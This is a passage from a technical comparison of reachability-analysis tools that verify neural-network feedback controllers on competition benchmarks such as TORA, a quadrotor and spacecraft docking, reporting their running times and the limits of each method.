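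Among the tools in the current competition, CROWN-Reach is the most similar to the optimization-based methods. It bounds the network with linear functions, as Reach-LP does, and can tune their slopes with α-CROWN. It then combines these bounds with Flow*'s Taylor models of the plant. This design is close to Sherlock's from 2019, but it uses bound propagation instead of the regression and the MILP. If the reachable sets are too loose, CROWN-Reach splits the initial set and analyzes the pieces in parallel.

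### The 2026 edition

The other three tools in 2026 propagate sets without solving a MILP and are useful for comparison. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved sides. JuliaReach encloses the plant's motion in Taylor models and the network's output in zonotopes, which are simpler sets with flat sides. The third tool, immrax, uses intervals or polytopes.

The table gives times in seconds on the shared server, which has a 64-core AMD processor. "Undecided" means that the tool finished without a proof or a counterexample.

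| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Unicycle car | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | undecided | 67 | 825 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | undecided |

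The 12 problems contain 23 instances if every controller and variant is counted separately. CROWN-Reach settled 21 of them, by proof or counterexample. CORA settled 20 with the full initial set, and JuliaReach settled 15. Eight instances are variants of one aircraft collision-avoidance problem, and each tool run on them took less than half a second per variant, so the totals overstate how varied the successes are.

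The speed ranking varies by problem. CORA was about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, where CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 pieces. On the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach produced a proof by splitting the initial set into 225 pieces, while CORA produced none.

Smaller differences in speed are weak evidence about the methods. JuliaReach's time on TORA fell from 232 seconds in 2025 to 66 in 2026, on the same server, after its developers rewrote some of its libraries. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) records speed-ups of up to tenfold for returning tools, including JuliaReach on the same TORA problem.

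immrax was the fastest tool on several problems, with 0.12 seconds for cruise control and 0.04 for TORA with a tanh controller. However, it assumes that the controller updates its command continuously instead of holding it for a control period, so it analyzes a different closed loop. This can change the answer. The other three tools proved that the single pendulum's angle is within its limits from half a second on. With continuous feedback, one simulated trajectory was still outside the limits at that time, so the requirement fails. Both answers can be correct, because they concern different systems. On attitude control, the results table lists immrax's run as a falsification, while the text describes it as a proof.

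### MILP-based tools on the same problems

The best evidence on MILP-based tools since 2020 comes from papers that use the competition's problems in discrete time. Akinwande and colleagues compared OvertPoly with OVERTVerify and a discrete-time version of CORA, all on the same desktop processor, an AMD Ryzen 9 7950X. The comparison is not independent, because they developed OvertPoly and one of them, Sidrane, also developed OVERT.

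On the pendulum, all three tools finished in about a second, but CORA's final set had 35 times the volume of OVERTVerify's. On cruise control, CORA's set had about 50 million times the volume of OVERTVerify's, equivalent to being about 19 times wider in each of the six dimensions. CORA still proved the cruise-control requirement because it involves only some of the state variables. The proof took 4.8 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues chose the least precise CORA settings that gave a proof, so the volumes do not measure how tight its sets could have been.

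The TORA requirement limits all four variables, and CORA's set was too large to prove it. CORA crashed on the car benchmark. In 2026, CORA's developers verified TORA in nine seconds and the car in eight. The two TORA results are consistent because the discrete version of TORA has a much shorter control period and covers 2 time units instead of 20.

The car model has the same control period in both versions, so CORA's crash on it is harder to explain. In the later CLIPPER experiments, Akinwande and two of his co-authors ran CORA on a 50-step car model in 13 seconds, so the crash probably came from the particular setup rather than a limit of the method.

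The car is also the benchmark where MILPs compare worst with set propagation. OvertPoly took 66 minutes and OVERTVerify took four and a half hours, while the three tools in the 2026 table each needed about ten seconds or less. The tools ran on different computers, and the MILP-based ones solved an Euler version of the problem, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of several hundred times. The MILPs' tighter sets did not prove anything more, because set propagation was precise enough to show that the car reaches its goal. Discrete-time TORA is the only problem in this comparison that the MILP-based tools solved and a working run of CORA did not.

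The gap is similar for attitude control. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* reports that forward analysis with OvertPoly's method took 97 to 120 minutes for ten steps. In the competition, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach covered 30 steps in three to seven seconds. The controllers differ because the competition uses sigmoid neurons, while the MILP encoding required newly trained ReLU networks.

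Adding backward steps helped on some of these problems. The table gives the range of running times in seconds across three controller sizes, measured on the same type of processor as in the OvertPoly tests. The forward run checks both properties at once, while the combined method needs a separate run for each.

| Problem | Forward only | Combined, reach the goal | Combined, avoid the unsafe set |
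|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 2–3 | 10–17 | 6–9 |
| Unicycle car | 1,158–2,928 | 261–385 | 260–409 |
| Attitude control | 5,823–7,223 | 7,350–10,659 | 3,459–4,182 |

On the car problem, the combined method is two to four times faster, even counting the time for both runs. On the other two problems, checking both properties takes longer than forward analysis alone.

### Where the tools stop

#### Network size

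The competition provides little evidence about the largest network that each approach can handle. In both 2019 and 2026, no controller had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The largest number of network inputs rose from 5 to 12 between those years.

Results on the navigation problem suggest that how a controller is trained can matter more for verification than its size. A robot must pass an obstacle and reach a goal, using one of two controllers with the same architecture. The first was trained with standard reinforcement learning, and the second was trained on sets of states instead of single points to make it more robust. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. CROWN-Reach took 135 and 22 seconds, and JuliaReach could verify only the second.

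Even the number of unstable neurons predicts a MILP's running time only imperfectly. On TORA, Akinwande and colleagues tightened the neuron bounds with CROWN, which cut the number of unstable ReLUs from 126 to 53 but the running time by only 13%. Adding 100 constraints that tighten the LP relaxation shortened the TORA run from 520 to 305 seconds but lengthened a 30-step run on the car from 1,949 to 2,285 seconds.

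#### State variables and initial sets

The MILP runs on these shared problems involve at most six state variables. The quadrotor has 12, and CORA and CROWN-Reach verified it with initial intervals 0.8 wide for six of them. JuliaReach succeeded only when its developers made those intervals 100 times narrower. Sherlock's 17-variable quadrotor also started from intervals at most 0.01 wide. The number of state variables is therefore a poor measure of what a tool can verify unless the size of the initial set is also given.

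#### Horizon

Cart-pole is the longest problem in the 2026 set, with 500 control steps (one every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds), compared with 50 for the car and the quadrotor. CORA verified it in 227 seconds, but only after its developers shrank each side of the initial box to 40% of its length, which leaves about 2.6% of the volume. CROWN-Reach left it undecided. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps make the analysis more conservative because each step adds approximation error.

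#### Margin

A problem can also be hard because its requirement leaves almost no room for error. In the docking problem, a spacecraft approaches another under a speed limit that gets stricter as the two come closer. No tool has verified it for the full initial set, even though the plant is linear and the horizon is 40 steps. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit.

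The initial set probably makes the problem harder. At the point in the set closest to the target, the speed limit is 0.403 metres per second, and the fastest starting speed in the set is 0.396, so overestimating the speed by 0.007 at the start is enough to prevent a proof. JuliaReach succeeded when its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which lowered the fastest starting speed to 0.198.
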